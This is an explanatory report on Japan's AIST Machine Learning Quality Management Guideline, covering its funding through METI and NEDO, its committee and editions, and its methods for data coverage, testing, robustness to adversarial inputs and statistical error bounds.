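# Japan's machine learning quality management guidelines and government-funded AI assurance research at AIST

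## Who wrote the guideline, who paid for it and why

The Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline is a Japanese technical document for companies that build, buy or sell products containing machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies can use it to decide what quality a product needs, work towards that quality during development and operation, and show the result to customers. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, published the first edition in June 2020 and the latest, the fourth, in December 2023. Following the Guideline is voluntary. To accompany it, AIST has developed testing software, worked examples from industry and methods for measuring how accurate and stable a trained model is.

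### The ministry, the agency and the institute

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) makes Japan's industrial policy. AIST falls under METI and does applied research in fields from energy to computing. Between the ministry and the laboratories sits the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), which manages research that others carry out. It dates from 1980 and is one of the country's largest public bodies of this kind, according to one of its own project managers, 関根, in *プロジェクト概要と次世代人工知能技術開発への期待*. In fiscal 2016 it had 919 staff and a budget of about ¥130 billion. (Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March.)

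METI's *研究開発事業に係る技術評価書（事前評価）* (2019), written before the main project began, describes the funding. The state pays a grant to NEDO, which commissions companies, universities and other bodies to do the research. AIST receives its money from NEDO, as a company would.

NEDO commissioned the Guideline under project JPNP20006, the *Technology Development Project on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Evolving Together With Humans*, which ran from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024. METI had requested ¥3.7 billion for the first year. NEDO's closing evaluation, *人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業* (2025), gives ¥2.7 billion for that year and ¥13.85 billion for all five years, all for commissions that covered the full cost of the work. The total covers nineteen research themes, including language-learning software and tools for writing manga stories. AIST was the only contractor for one theme, its quality research.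 The evaluation doesn't give that theme's budget, because NEDO records the budgets of individual themes in a separate project ledger.

NEDO's interim evaluation, *人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業* (2022), lists Junichi Tsujii of AIST as leader of the whole project. NEDO's report that the quality theme met all its goals is therefore not fully independent of AIST.

Accounts differ on when the commission began and what followed it. Yoshiki Seo (妹尾 義樹), who started the project at AIST, writes in *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドラインとエコシステムの構築について* (2024) that the commission ran from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2023 and that METI paid AIST directly from 2024. NEDO dates the start to 2019, under an earlier AI and robotics project, and describes the fiscal 2024 work as AIST's own. AIST's technical companion to the Guideline, *機械学習品質評価・向上技術に関する報告書* (2024), also covers research from 2019 to 2023. Whichever start date is right,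 the first edition must rest largely on work from before JPNP20006, since it came out three months into that project's first year. In April 2025 AIST began another NEDO commission, this time on AI safety.

### What buyers could not specify and sellers could not show

A company that orders a conventional program can write down what the program must do and test the delivery against the list. Around 2018 neither step worked well for machine learning. Yutaka Oiwa (大岩 寛), who leads the Guideline project at AIST, describes the consequences for vendors in *機械学習品質マネジメントプロジェクトのご紹介* (大岩 2022). Vendors could not promise a given quality, so customers hesitated and projects stalled at the proof of concept, the small trial before a real order. When a product malfunctioned, the vendor could not prove that it had taken due care and risked full liability for outcomes that nobody had foreseen. The parties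 to a contract could not tell a defect from a request that went beyond the original plan, so maintenance could drag on without end. A careful vendor also could not show how its product differed from one that a rival had carelessly built from cheap data.

That account comes from someone with a remedy to offer, and it gives no count of lost deals. But the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body, reported much the same trouble in its 2021 handbook on AI quality in contracts, *契約締結におけるAI品質ハンドブック*. The handbook describes negotiations that ran into difficulty over performance guarantees, and contract problems after delivery when accuracy fell short of expectations. JDLA attributes this to such systems continuing to learn after launch, which makes it hard to pin down their quality when the contract is signed. Many deployed models do not learn between updates, but the difficulty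 remains because nobody can tell from a model's specification how it will perform on inputs it has not seen.

METI and NEDO saw AI quality as a problem of industrial policy. In the interim evaluation, NEDO said the lack of established methods for evaluating and managing AI quality was a barrier to using AI wherever its outputs have large social or economic effects.

### Why ordinary quality control falls short

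In conventional quality assurance, as 大岩 (2021) describes it in *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン策定と標準化の取り組み*, engineers list every risk in advance, assign a countermeasure for each to some part of the program, and confirm at inspection that all the countermeasures are in place. They call the product safe when the list has no gaps. With machine learning, this procedure fails in several ways. Even if developers include a hazard in the training data, the model may still misjudge it. They cannot make out the structure of what the model has learned, so they cannot show that their tests cover it. When they correct one fault, they may also change the model's behaviour elsewhere without knowing where.

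The fourth edition of the Guideline, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), traces the gap to the environment, to change over time and to data.

To write rules by hand, programmers have to study the conditions in which the program will run. Machine learning removes that need, which is much of its attraction. In an example from 妹尾, nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat, across breeds, postures and lighting, yet a developer can train a model that finds cats. But when developers stop writing rules, they also stop studying the conditions, so a rare condition that nobody has thought about may be missing from both the training data and the tests. AIST therefore wants developers to analyse the environment early in design, with the right level of detail decided for each system.

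Conditions also change once a product is in use. A programmer can reason to some extent about situations that have not yet occurred, but a model built from existing data may not adapt to such changes. Some systems reach a usable quality only after further training on data from the first period of operation. AIST therefore concludes that the parties to a contract should plan and price the work of the operating phase from the start. An update meant to improve a system can also make it worse. A product must still be of good quality at launch, and most of the checks in the Guideline come before operation begins. The quality a system needs can also change during operation, for instance when a company withdraws the person who supervised the system at first, and the company then has to change its quality target at the same time.

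AIST treats data quality as a means to a good product and a possible cause of a bad one, never as a goal in itself. Data can still be a product in their own right when one firm collects and labels them and another trains the model. An attacker may also plant false examples that simple numerical tests do not reveal, in which case only some assurance about where the data came from will help. The committee prefers to express quality in numbers but accepts qualitative control of data where numbers are not enough.

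Some of these reasons are more specific to machine learning than others. 大岩 concedes that an overwhelming variety of environments is a risk for any software that acts in the physical world. The software's structure, which comes from statistics and which its makers cannot inspect part by part, is specific to machine learning.

### The committee

AIST has run the Committee for Machine Learning Quality Management (AIQM) since September 2018. 大岩 lists more than ten participating companies, including product makers and large and mid-sized IT vendors, with METI, NEDO and the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency as observers. A task force met about once a week to work out the details. AIST's formal partner was the National Institute of Informatics, a public institute for computer science. The foreword of the first edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2020), already names the two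 as joint conveners.

By fiscal 2023 the committee had 21 members. Thirteen came from ten companies, including Toyota, Denso, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC, Panasonic and IBM Japan. They contributed as individual engineers, and their opinions do not commit their employers. These engineers know what a development team can realistically do. But most of the people deciding how much checking is enough came from firms that would have to do it, and the membership list includes no consumer organisation.

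大岩 lists the committee's aims under two headings. The first is public acceptance and safety, which involves protecting users by keeping shoddy AI off the market and lowering the risk to providers by setting a clearer standard for product liability. The second is a healthy and competitive supply chain, in which data suppliers, model builders and product makers all manage quality, and buyers and suppliers can agree on clear terms. The second heading also includes a national aim, to provide a measure for demonstrating the worth of Japanese-made AI.

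The committee expects both sides of a contract to use the guideline. The buyer can adapt it to the product and write the result into the specification, and the supplier can use it to organise the work and justify the hours and the price. AIST also hopes that standards bodies and independent inspectors will one day use it as a technical starting point for certification.

### Four editions

The committee separates external qualities from internal ones. An external quality is what the system requires the machine learning component to provide, the component being the part whose behaviour comes from a trained model. One example is risk avoidance, which means that the component rarely produces harmful outputs. An internal quality is a property of the data, the model, the software or its operation that developers can measure or manage. Most of the revisions since 2020 have added qualities of one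 kind or the other. The dates below come from AIST's publication page, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. The changes come from the fourth edition's own record and, for the first edition, from 妹尾.

| Edition | Japanese | English | Main content or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 June 2020 | 12 February 2021 | Centred on risk avoidance and AI performance; eight internal qualities |
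| 2nd | 5 July 2021 | 4 February 2022 | New definition of fairness; chapters on fairness and security; validity of data becomes separate from accuracy of the model, making nine internal qualities |
| 3rd | 2 August 2022 | 20 January 2023 | Privacy and security become external qualities; fairness chapter reorganised |
| 4th | 12 December 2023 | To be published | Adds analysis of the problem's structure before design, continuous monitoring and recording in operation, and internal qualities specific to fairness, privacy and security; fourteen in all |

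The fourth edition changed the structure most. Earlier, fairness, privacy and security had their own chapters, somewhat apart from the main procedure. The committee has now moved their requirements into the same chapters as everything else, so teams meet them while working through the data or the model. Only the third edition, with its older list of nine, is available to readers who depend on English.

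### Functional safety

Much of the committee's thinking comes from functional safety, the engineering discipline of making control systems fail rarely and, when they do fail, fail safely. Its general international standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the most demanding. For example, a chemical reactor may have a sensor that closes the feed valve when the pressure gets too high. For a function like this, which is needed only occasionally, SIL 1 requires that it fail on average in fewer than one in ten of the cases where it is needed. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, so the limit at SIL 3 is one in a thousand. 大岩 calls SIL compliance almost compulsory in fields where safety matters, very expensive, and nearly unknown to people with a background in AI. The committee wrote the Guideline to be compatible with SIL. Where functional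 safety is a strong requirement, a company first applies IEC 61508 or an equivalent standard, then uses the Guideline for the machine learning component, to supplement and partly replace the methods IEC 61508 prescribes for software. The committee's scale for risk avoidance keeps the four SIL levels and adds three below them.

### Scope and legal status

The Guideline has no legal force. Some of its provisions are labelled "normative", but they bind only companies that choose to adopt it. AIST publishes the text under an open licence that lets anyone adapt it, and expects industries and individual firms to write more specific versions. The committee takes ethical demands from law and public principles, as 大岩 explains, rather than trying to define what is ethically right. It then works out what engineers need to do to meet those demands. The Guideline leaves out organisational quality management,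 such as the allocation of responsibility and resources.

The technical scope is narrower than the title suggests, because the committee mainly had supervised learning in mind, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The approach can extend to other methods if developers can supply right answers for at least part of the test data. AIST's example is a machine that learns its movements by trial and error, where engineers know which movements it must never make even though nobody may know the best one. The scope excludes problems where the developer cannot say what the right answer is, such as a game-playing program stronger than the people who made it.

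In June 2024 妹尾 said that the Guideline, as it stood, could not be applied to generative AI or to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers build on. Their supply chain is more complex, so it is hard for any one company to take responsibility for all of it, and judging free-form output is like marking an essay question. AIST has since written separate guidelines for generative and multimodal AI.

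Frontier models are foundation models at or near the limit of current capability. Their builders often cannot specify the right answer to a user's request, so it is unclear how much a method that depends on checkable answers can help make these models safe.

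## How the data are analysed and checked

A company can decide how much risk avoidance, performance and fairness a machine learning component needs, but it cannot measure most of this directly. AIST therefore sets requirements for internal qualities, which developers can measure or manage. The fourth edition of its guidelines lists fourteen of these qualities in five groups.

| Group | Internal quality | Meaning |
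|---|---|---|
| A: Problem and data design | A-0 Prior analysis of the problem | The team understands the hazards, goals and social expectations behind the quality requirements |
| | A-1 Problem domain analysis | The team has described all the situations that the component should expect to meet |
| | A-2 Data design | The team has chosen the combinations of conditions for which it needs data |
| B: Datasets | B-1 Coverage | Each chosen combination has enough data, with enough variety |
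| | B-2 Uniformity | Situations appear in the dataset as often as they occur in use |
| | B-3 Adequacy of data | Each record and its label suit the purpose |
| | B-4 Adequacy for particular external qualities | The data meet extra requirements for fairness and privacy |
| C: Trained model | C-1 Correctness | The model responds as intended to inputs from the datasets |
| | C-2 Stability | The model responds as intended to other inputs |
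| | C-3 Adequacy for particular external qualities | The model meets extra requirements for fairness, privacy and security |
| D: Software | D-1 Reliability | The training and prediction programs work correctly |
| | D-2 Other reliability | The software handles problems that remain after work on the data and the model |
| E: Operation | E-0 Monitoring and recording | The operator keeps continuous records of the running system |
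| | E-1 Maintaining quality | The quality at launch lasts as conditions change |

Most of the qualities in Groups A and B, which concern the data, have requirements at Levels 1, 2 and 3, and each level includes the one below. The level depends partly on the AI safety level (AISL), a scale with seven steps (0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4) for how reliably the component must avoid harm. AISL 0.1 leads to at least Level 1, AISL 0.2 to at least Level 2, and AISL 1 to Level 3. The required levels for AI performance (AIPL) and fairness (AIFL), which each run from 0 to 2, usually translate directly, so that AIPL 2 leads to at least Level 2. AISL 2 to 4 have no written data requirements beyond Level 3, and AIST says only that it will consider what to add.

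### Before collecting data

A-0 covers the work a team does before preparing training data. The team looks at the planned use of the product, the laws that apply and any experience with similar products, and works out where quality problems could come from. For risk avoidance, AIST recommends established methods of hazard analysis, such as those in IEC 61508 or in ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars. For AI performance, the team usually produces a set of key performance indicators. For security, the team lists what attackers could target and how, ranks the threats and plans countermeasures. It does this before handing the specification to the designers and again when it checks what they deliver.

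Fairness takes more work because people disagree about what it means. AIST discusses software that marks a university entrance exam and decides who passes. If fairness means giving all candidates the same questions, the software should judge only the answers. But a university may want the candidates with the most academic potential, in which case the software may have to correct for past disadvantages in schooling that affect the marks. Developers have to choose which meaning of fairness to use, name the sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, and decide whether they may alter the data or the model to remove discrimination. They also decide in advance what to do if none of the permitted methods works, including whether to stop the project.

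They then trace how a sensitive attribute could influence the output through other attributes, because deleting it from the data does not remove its effects on them. They also look for hidden factors that two attributes both depend on. If the developers overlook such a factor, a model may learn a correlation that does not exist or that actually runs the other way, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

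To protect privacy, the team identifies any personal data and checks that people have consented to the planned use. For example, if people supplied photographs of their faces for software that estimates age, reusing the photographs to estimate race would probably go beyond their consent.

A-0 has no Levels 1 to 3. In it, the team produces a list of hazards, performance targets, a fairness policy, an inventory of personal data and a security assessment.

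### Choosing attributes

In A-1, the team turns these findings into features, which AIST calls attributes, that it can use to sort data. For a camera system that reads traffic lights, time of day is an attribute with the values day and night.

It is hard to decide how finely to divide the situations a system may face. AIST points out that if people analysed every situation down to the smallest difference, they could write the result as an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. But if the team leaves out something important, the fault may not appear until the final trial of the whole system, or after launch.

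AIST lists eight kinds of difference, roughly ordered by how strong the case is for making them attributes. The list starts with differences that change the right answer, such as the digits 0 to 9 in a program that reads numbers. It then covers differences that the specification mentions, such as pedestrians and bicycles when a car must avoid both, and then conditions that could sharply reduce performance, such as bad weather, darkness or backlight. Teams will usually need attributes for all of these.

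Further down, the choice is less clear. A model may treat vertical and horizontal traffic lights as different objects although the right answer is the same. The team may also have no reliable way to collect data evenly for some features. Developers should almost always leave the differences at the bottom to the learning algorithm. Nobody can list all the ways of writing an 8, but a large random sample will probably contain them. Software can also produce shifted or rotated copies of a picture as needed.

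AIST recommends brainstorming candidates from NASA's general list of 26 hazards, records of earlier systems, the customer's knowledge of the business and odd results from the proof of concept. It admits that this brainstorming has no right answer and that data can hardly show how complete the result is.

The team also excludes combinations that the product doesn't need to handle, such as snow in summer in Tokyo, but it has to keep rare combinations that do occur, such as snow in spring. Without a record of these decisions, nobody could tell later whether a gap in the data is harmless.

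At Level 1, the team examines and records the main causes of poor quality and chooses attributes to match. At Level 2, it systematically analyses the risks to the whole product, decides which of them need countermeasures, and records how it chose its attributes and values. At Level 3, it also searches its own and other people's earlier studies, and it must use an engineering method such as fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Where fairness matters, the team also writes down its definition of fairness and chooses how to measure it in the data and in the output. At AIFL 2, it must model how the attributes influence one another.

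### From attributes to cases

In A-2, the team decides which combinations of attribute values, called "cases" by AIST, it must have data for. If only ten or twenty combinations are possible, each one becomes a case. But a real product can easily have ten or more attributes, and often has between 10,000 and a million combinations. Many of these would have only a handful of examples or none, which is too few to judge whether the model has learned them.

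The traffic-light example has three colours, two times of day and six kinds of weather, which make 36 combinations, and a real list would be longer. Software testers reduce such numbers with pair-wise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different attributes to occur together in at least one case. For example, red must occur with snow, snow with night and red with night, but all three need not occur together.

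Since each of the six kinds of weather has to meet each of the three colours, the team needs at least 18 cases. Eighteen are also enough if it alternates day and night:

| Weather | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | day | night | day |
| Cloudy | night | day | night |
| Light rain | day | night | day |
| Heavy rain | night | day | night |
| Snow | day | night | day |
| Fog | night | day | night |

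Every row and every column contains both day and night, so every pair appears, but half of the 36 combinations are missing, including a red light on a snowy night.

A case can also leave some attributes unspecified. AIST gives the example of rain at night with any colour of light. One picture may then count towards several cases. For example, a picture of a red light in the rain by day counts towards "rain by day", "red by day" and "red in the rain".

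The saving is larger when there are more attributes. In another example, a program forecasts a shop's sales from five kinds of day, five kinds of weather, seven times of day, four seasons and whether there is an event nearby. That gives 5 × 5 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 1,400 combinations. (AIST's second English edition lists the same attributes but gives the total as 700, an error that the fourth edition corrects.) Pair-wise coverage needs at least 35 cases, because each of the seven times of day must be paired with each of the five kinds of weather.

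At Level 1, the team needs cases for each major risk factor, for combined risks and for major risks under important outside conditions. At Level 2, particularly important risk factors should in principle reach pair-wise coverage. If snow is such a factor, it must occur with every colour and at both times of day, as it does across the three cases in the snow row above. If the team has already identified snow at night as a combined risk, it needs a case of snow at night for each colour, so it must add back the red light on a snowy night.

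At Level 3, the team chooses a coverage rule on engineering grounds, with a stricter rule where the risks are more serious. The team may go as far as triple-wise coverage, in which every combination of three values from different attributes must appear in at least one case. For the shop, that would take at least 175 cases.

### Variety within each case

B-1 requires enough data for each case, and enough variety in everything that the attributes leave out, because a case does not help much if all of its pictures come from one street. A program that finds cats, for example, should not learn only from calico cats. For traffic lights, AIST wants pictures from different prefectures, with lights of different paintwork and height, seen from different distances and on different kinds of road.

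Nobody has listed most of these remaining differences, so the team cannot check them one by one. It has to rely mainly on a good plan for where, when and how much data to collect. It can also go back to the attributes it considered but dropped, and check whether any of their values are overrepresented in the data within each case.

At Level 1, the team picks sources and samples it can expect to be free of bias, records what it did, and confirms that each case has enough data for training and testing. If a case has too little data, the team may relax the coverage rule, but it must note what to test later in the complete system. At Level 2, the team estimates how often each value or case occurs, compares the data with that estimate, and checks the variety within each case. At Level 3, it must measure that variety in some way, for instance by testing for unexpected correlations.

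Fairness requires a higher level here than it does for most other qualities. AIFL 1 already requires Level 2, and AIFL 2 requires Level 3. AIST's reason is that skewed data are an important cause of unfairness.

### Rare cases against a true sample

A dataset can contain plenty of data for every case and still misrepresent how often each case occurs. Under B-2, the team considers whether situations appear in the data as often as they do in use. Models generally predict more accurately when they learn from data that matches these frequencies, but such data contains very few examples of anything rare. AIST calculates that if an event occurs once in a million times and the model needs 100 examples of it, an unbiased dataset would need 100 million records.

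Whether the data should match how often conditions occur in reality or include extra examples of rare ones depends on the product. AIST assumes that Tokyo has snow on the ground on one or two days a year, so of 10,000 pictures taken at random over a year, roughly 27 to 55 would show snow. A model that misread all of them could still be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But a self-driving car that misreads a snowy scene could run a red light, so its developer may include far more pictures of snow than random sampling would give.

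If the shop's model learns heavily from one or two snowy days, its forecasts for all the other days may get worse, and the shop may earn less over the year. Its developer will therefore probably prefer a true sample. Where fairness matters, the choice depends on what kind of fairness the product needs. A developer could also choose differently for training and testing, for example by training a model on extra snowy days but measuring its average performance on a true sample.

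B-2 has two scales. The scale for risk avoidance has the steps S1, for AISL 0.1, and S2, for AISL 0.2 and 1. At S1, the team confirms that the risky cases have enough data and, if rare ones do not, considers concentrating on them in training. At S2, it also uses the expected frequencies to estimate in advance how much data each case will have. The scale for performance and fairness, E1 and E2, largely repeats Levels 1 and 2 of B-1, but at E2 the team compares frequencies across the whole range of situations. If a product must meet both E2 and the requirements for risk avoidance, the team must examine how extra training on rare cases affects all the others, but AIST gives no formula for the compromise.

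### Records and labels

B-3 concerns the individual records, which must be accurate, recent, genuine and relevant to the task. In supervised learning, each label must be right as well. (The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, has since published its own guidebook on data quality.)

Labelling can be ambiguous. If a pedestrian is very far away or mostly behind a parked van, one worker may mark the figure and another may not. Inconsistent labels make the model less accurate, and they make the tests less reliable because the test data have them too. AIST recommends writing down a detailed labelling policy early, since relabelling is expensive. When the requirements change during development, the team has to recheck whether its data and labels still suit them.

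Teams also need a policy for unusual records. A strange reading may come from a faulty measurement, which the team should delete, or from a rare event, which it badly needs in the data. Software can find such records, but people have to decide what to do with them, and they may decide differently for a product that must be safe than for one that must do well on average. A team that accepts only recent data may also have too few examples of rare cases.

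Deliberately planted data are harder to deal with, especially if they are also in the test set, where they can hide the damage. In 2023 AIST knew of no general method for detecting such data before training when the dataset came from an outside source.

At Level 1, the team checks that the data source suits the problem and writes down rules for labels and outliers. It either has all labellers follow one standard or double-checks their work, and it considers whether data could be outdated or tampered with. At Level 2, data preparation becomes part of formal quality control. The team decides how much variation in labels it will accept, records doubtful decisions, and sets requirements for outside suppliers. At Level 3, the team analyses the risks from label design and tampering, and inspects or audits outsourced work.

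### Fairness and privacy in the data

B-4 adds requirements that apply only to fairness or privacy. At AIFL 1, the team measures the fairness of the dataset and records the result. If the result misses the target and the team controls the training data, it must at least correct faults in how it collected the data, such as having far fewer examples of one group. At AIFL 2, it must also consider correcting for discrimination in society, which an accurate sample would reproduce. It might, for example, adjust attributes from which a model could infer a person's race. A team that cannot change the data must plan how to limit the effect later, in the model or elsewhere in the system.

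AIST also expects training data produced by other AI systems to cause problems. Generative models tend to favour the majority, so repeated training on their output could reduce variety and strengthen existing bias.

Privacy has no separate levels. The team checks the data against the law and people's consent, and removes or blurs identifying details, for instance by keeping only the month and year of a birth date. It also looks for outliers, because models tend to memorise them and attackers may then be able to recover them. The team can delete an outlier or add similar records. Adding records is often better, because deletion may remove a rare case that the team needs for coverage.

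### Unlisted hazards and combinations of three

All this work depends heavily on the list of attributes. AIST concedes that if a team overlooked an attribute while brainstorming, checking the distribution of the data will not reveal it. For example, if nobody thought of a traffic light reflected in a shop window, no case will mention reflections, so the dataset can reach full pair-wise coverage without containing any. Test data based on the same list can have the same gap. Varied data collection may include a few reflections by chance. During testing, engineers can analyse which parts of the input influence the output and sometimes find that the model relies on the wrong feature, but only if the overlooked attribute leaves a visible trace in the data.

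Pair-wise coverage can also miss failures that need three conditions at once. A model may cope with red lights at night, red lights in snow and snowy nights, yet fail at a red light on a snowy night. Testers of ordinary software can often accept that risk because, according to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), experience shows that a limited number of interactions among components cause nearly all failures. One likely reason is that programmers tend to write rules that check only a few conditions at a time. A trained model does not consist of such rules, so the same pattern may not hold.

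There is some evidence that coverage helps with learned models. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure that Lanus and colleagues devised of which combinations occur in one dataset but not in another. They found that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better-performing model. This is a good reason to collect varied combinations, but it does not show that covering pairs is enough.

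Predicting individual errors is a harder test. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that coverage predicts errors better with metric learning, a technique that teaches a model which inputs are similar. This suggests that the categories people choose may not be the ones that matter most to a model. The paper also notes that other researchers have criticised the use of combinatorial coverage in deep learning, and that testers must first divide continuous quantities into a finite set of values. In the traffic light example, the single value "heavy rain" includes everything from a steady downpour to a typhoon, and a model could fail at one end of that range but not the other.

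A more general weakness, according to *TestifAI* (2026), is that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning produce varied tests and measure coverage but do not predict how combined conditions will affect a model. A team that has reached pairwise coverage therefore knows which combinations it has tried, but has no estimate of how often the model will fail on the others.

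## How the trained model, its software and its operation are checked

When the datasets are ready, the team trains the model and finds out how well it works. It checks the model itself (Group C), the programs that train and run it (Group D) and the system in daily use (Group E). Four of the seven qualities in these groups have requirements at Levels 1 to 3:

| Quality | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
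|---|---|---|---|
| C-1 Correctness | Prepare enough test data for the chosen cases; decide in advance which errors are acceptable | Set pass marks for validation too; test on real data and on altered copies; look inside the model for obvious mistakes where possible | Plan how to check from inside that the model has learned enough; link its tests to those of the whole system, above all for risky cases |
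| C-2 Stability | Record the methods used to make the model stable, and its resistance to noise | Record its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs | Guarantee some stability on data outside the datasets |
| D-1 Reliability of programs | Choose software with a good record; watch for new defects; consider how the development computer differs from the final one | Evaluate the software; prefer software of SIL 1 quality; organise maintenance; test under the computing conditions of real use | Confirm SIL 1 quality, or a higher SIL if the system needs it; confirm that the model behaves the same on the final device |
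| E-1 Maintaining quality | Plan for a severe loss of quality; control later training as strictly as the first | Monitor errors in use; repeat the original tests before an update | Build permanent monitoring with staff; block bad automatic updates; test updates on old and regularly renewed data |

AIST links these levels to the required risk avoidance, performance and fairness in the same way as for most of the data qualities. The exception is fairness in operation, where AIFL 1 requires Level 2 and AIFL 2 requires Level 3.

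### Correctness on the prepared data

A model can memorise its training examples and get them all right but still fail on new ones, a problem called overfitting. The team therefore keeps some labelled data out of training. It uses a validation set to compare versions of the model during development and a test set to judge the finished model. AIST warns that when inputs are noisy, a perfect training score may be a sign of overfitting.

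Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. A team might divide 10,000 labelled pictures into five parts, train a model on four and check it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for checking. The five scores show how much the result depends on which pictures the model was trained on. None of the checks covers situations that are missing from all 10,000 pictures.

AIST sets no minimum accuracy. The team chooses its own pass marks, and must do so before testing so that it can't lower them after a poor result. It can also set different limits for different errors, since a car that mistakes a red light for green may kill someone, while the opposite mistake makes it stop needlessly. Software such as the Qunomon test platform can run many of these tests automatically.

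### Tests without a known answer

Testers usually compare a program's output with a known correct answer. But nobody knows in advance which model a training program should produce, and for many inputs nobody has recorded the answer the model should give. AIST describes metamorphic testing as the standard way around this problem. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as expected. If a picture of a traffic light becomes slightly darker, the model should report the same colour. If someone swaps two columns throughout a table of training data, a model trained on the new table should perform about as well as the old one.

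Metamorphic testing misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. A model that reports green for every traffic light will also report green for the darkened pictures, so it passes. The team still needs labelled tests to find such errors.

Testers also want to know whether they have tried enough different inputs. For ordinary programs, they often measure how much of the code their tests have run. Researchers working on neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units called neurons, proposed a similar measure called neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input activates it, so

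neuron coverage = neurons activated by the tests ÷ all neurons.

Researchers hoped that tests with high neuron coverage would exercise more of what the model had learned and so expose more faults. The evidence AIST reviews is mostly discouraging. In 2021 work on a testing method called RoBOT, Wang and colleagues reported that neuron coverage correlated only weakly with resistance to misleading inputs. Other results link coverage more to the model's capacity than to its faults. A highly accurate model can have lower coverage than a less accurate one. Even for ordinary software, experiments have shown only a weak link between code coverage and the number of faults found.

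AIST concludes that the field needs other measures, such as ones based on the model's error function, but still sees some use for neuron coverage as an easily computed indicator of activity inside the model. Another measure, surprise adequacy, compares the model's internal activity on a test input with its activity on the training data. A large difference suggests an unusual input, so engineers can use the measure to find rare cases to examine, but neither surprise adequacy nor neuron coverage shows how often the model will fail.

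### How much clean tests can prove

AIST leaves the amount of test data to the team, which estimates it from the proof of concept and past experience. A team that wants to prove a low failure rate by testing alone can work out how much data it needs with a standard calculation that is not part of the Guideline.

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in real use. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean result would be surprising, so the team can rule out that value of *p* with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate it cannot rule out is

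*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests with no failures, the team can therefore claim a failure rate below about 1 per cent. The next table applies the formula to the SIL limits for functions needed only occasionally.

| Level | Must fail in fewer than | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

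A single failure raises the last number to about 47,000. If the team then retrains the model to correct the failure, it has a new model and must start counting again. It also needs new test data, because the old data have influenced the design.

The test cases must be independent and come from real use. Thirty thousand frames from one drive are not independent, since each frame looks much like the one before. A test set with extra snow does not show how often the model fails over a normal year.

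A true random sample contains few rare scenes. In Tokyo, 30,000 random pictures would include about 80 to 160 with snow. Even if the model gets every one right, the team can only conclude that it fails on less than 2 to 4 per cent of snowy scenes. The team therefore needs a true random sample to measure the overall failure rate and a separate sample for each dangerous condition.

### Stability on other inputs

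Under C-2, the team checks how the model responds to inputs that are in none of its datasets. AIST distinguishes overfitting from a fault in which a tiny change to the input produces a very different output, even though the input's meaning stays the same. The change may be accidental, such as dirt on a lens, or deliberate, such as small stickers on a road sign. Engineers call a deliberately altered input of this kind an adversarial example.

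At Level 1, AIST recommends common defences against overfitting. Developers can stop training when the validation error begins to rise, penalise very large weights (the numbers a model adjusts in training), randomly switch off neurons during training, or combine the outputs of several models. They then add random noise to the test data and measure how much accuracy falls.

Random noise rarely hits on the most damaging change, so at Level 2 engineers search for it. How close they have to go to the original input gives a measure of stability. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for input *x*, the model is stable around *x* up to a distance *r* when

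*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *r*,

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the change. The largest such *r* is the maximum safe radius, which AIST uses as its measure of robustness in the technical companion to the Guideline.

A search can only put an upper limit on the radius. If an engineer finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.03, the radius cannot exceed 0.03. If the engineer finds none, the radius remains unknown, because a better search might succeed. Formal verification proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Exact proofs require so much computation that they work only for networks of limited size. For larger networks, researchers calculate a smaller distance that is certainly safe, or one that is safe with, for example, 99 per cent confidence.

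Developers can also make the model more stable. In adversarial training, they look for misleading inputs, called adversarial examples, and teach the model the right answers to them. In randomised smoothing, they run the model several times with random noise and average the results. The repeated runs make each answer take longer, and more noise makes the model more stable but less accurate. Since no training method removes all adversarial examples, AIST also recommends software that detects and rejects them during operation.

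Level 3 of the Guideline requires a guarantee, which is ahead of the available technology. AIST describes verification and guaranteed adversarial training as research that it hopes companies will be able to use at Level 3 in future. For now, it recommends forms of randomised smoothing that come with a proof, and statistical bounds on the error rate. A safe radius covers only small changes to the inputs that engineers have examined. Heavy snow on a traffic light changes a large part of the picture, so a model can have a good safe radius around every test picture and still fail in snow.

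### AIST's research on statistical bounds

A bound on the generalisation error is a statement that, with a chosen confidence, the model's error rate on all inputs of the same kind is no higher than a certain value. The 3/*n* rule is a special case for tests without failures. When there are some failures, a simple textbook bound, Hoeffding's inequality, states that with confidence 1 − δ

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

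With 1,000 test pictures and 90 per cent confidence, the last term is about 3.4 percentage points. A model that misread 5 per cent of the pictures would therefore have a true error rate of at most 8.4 per cent.

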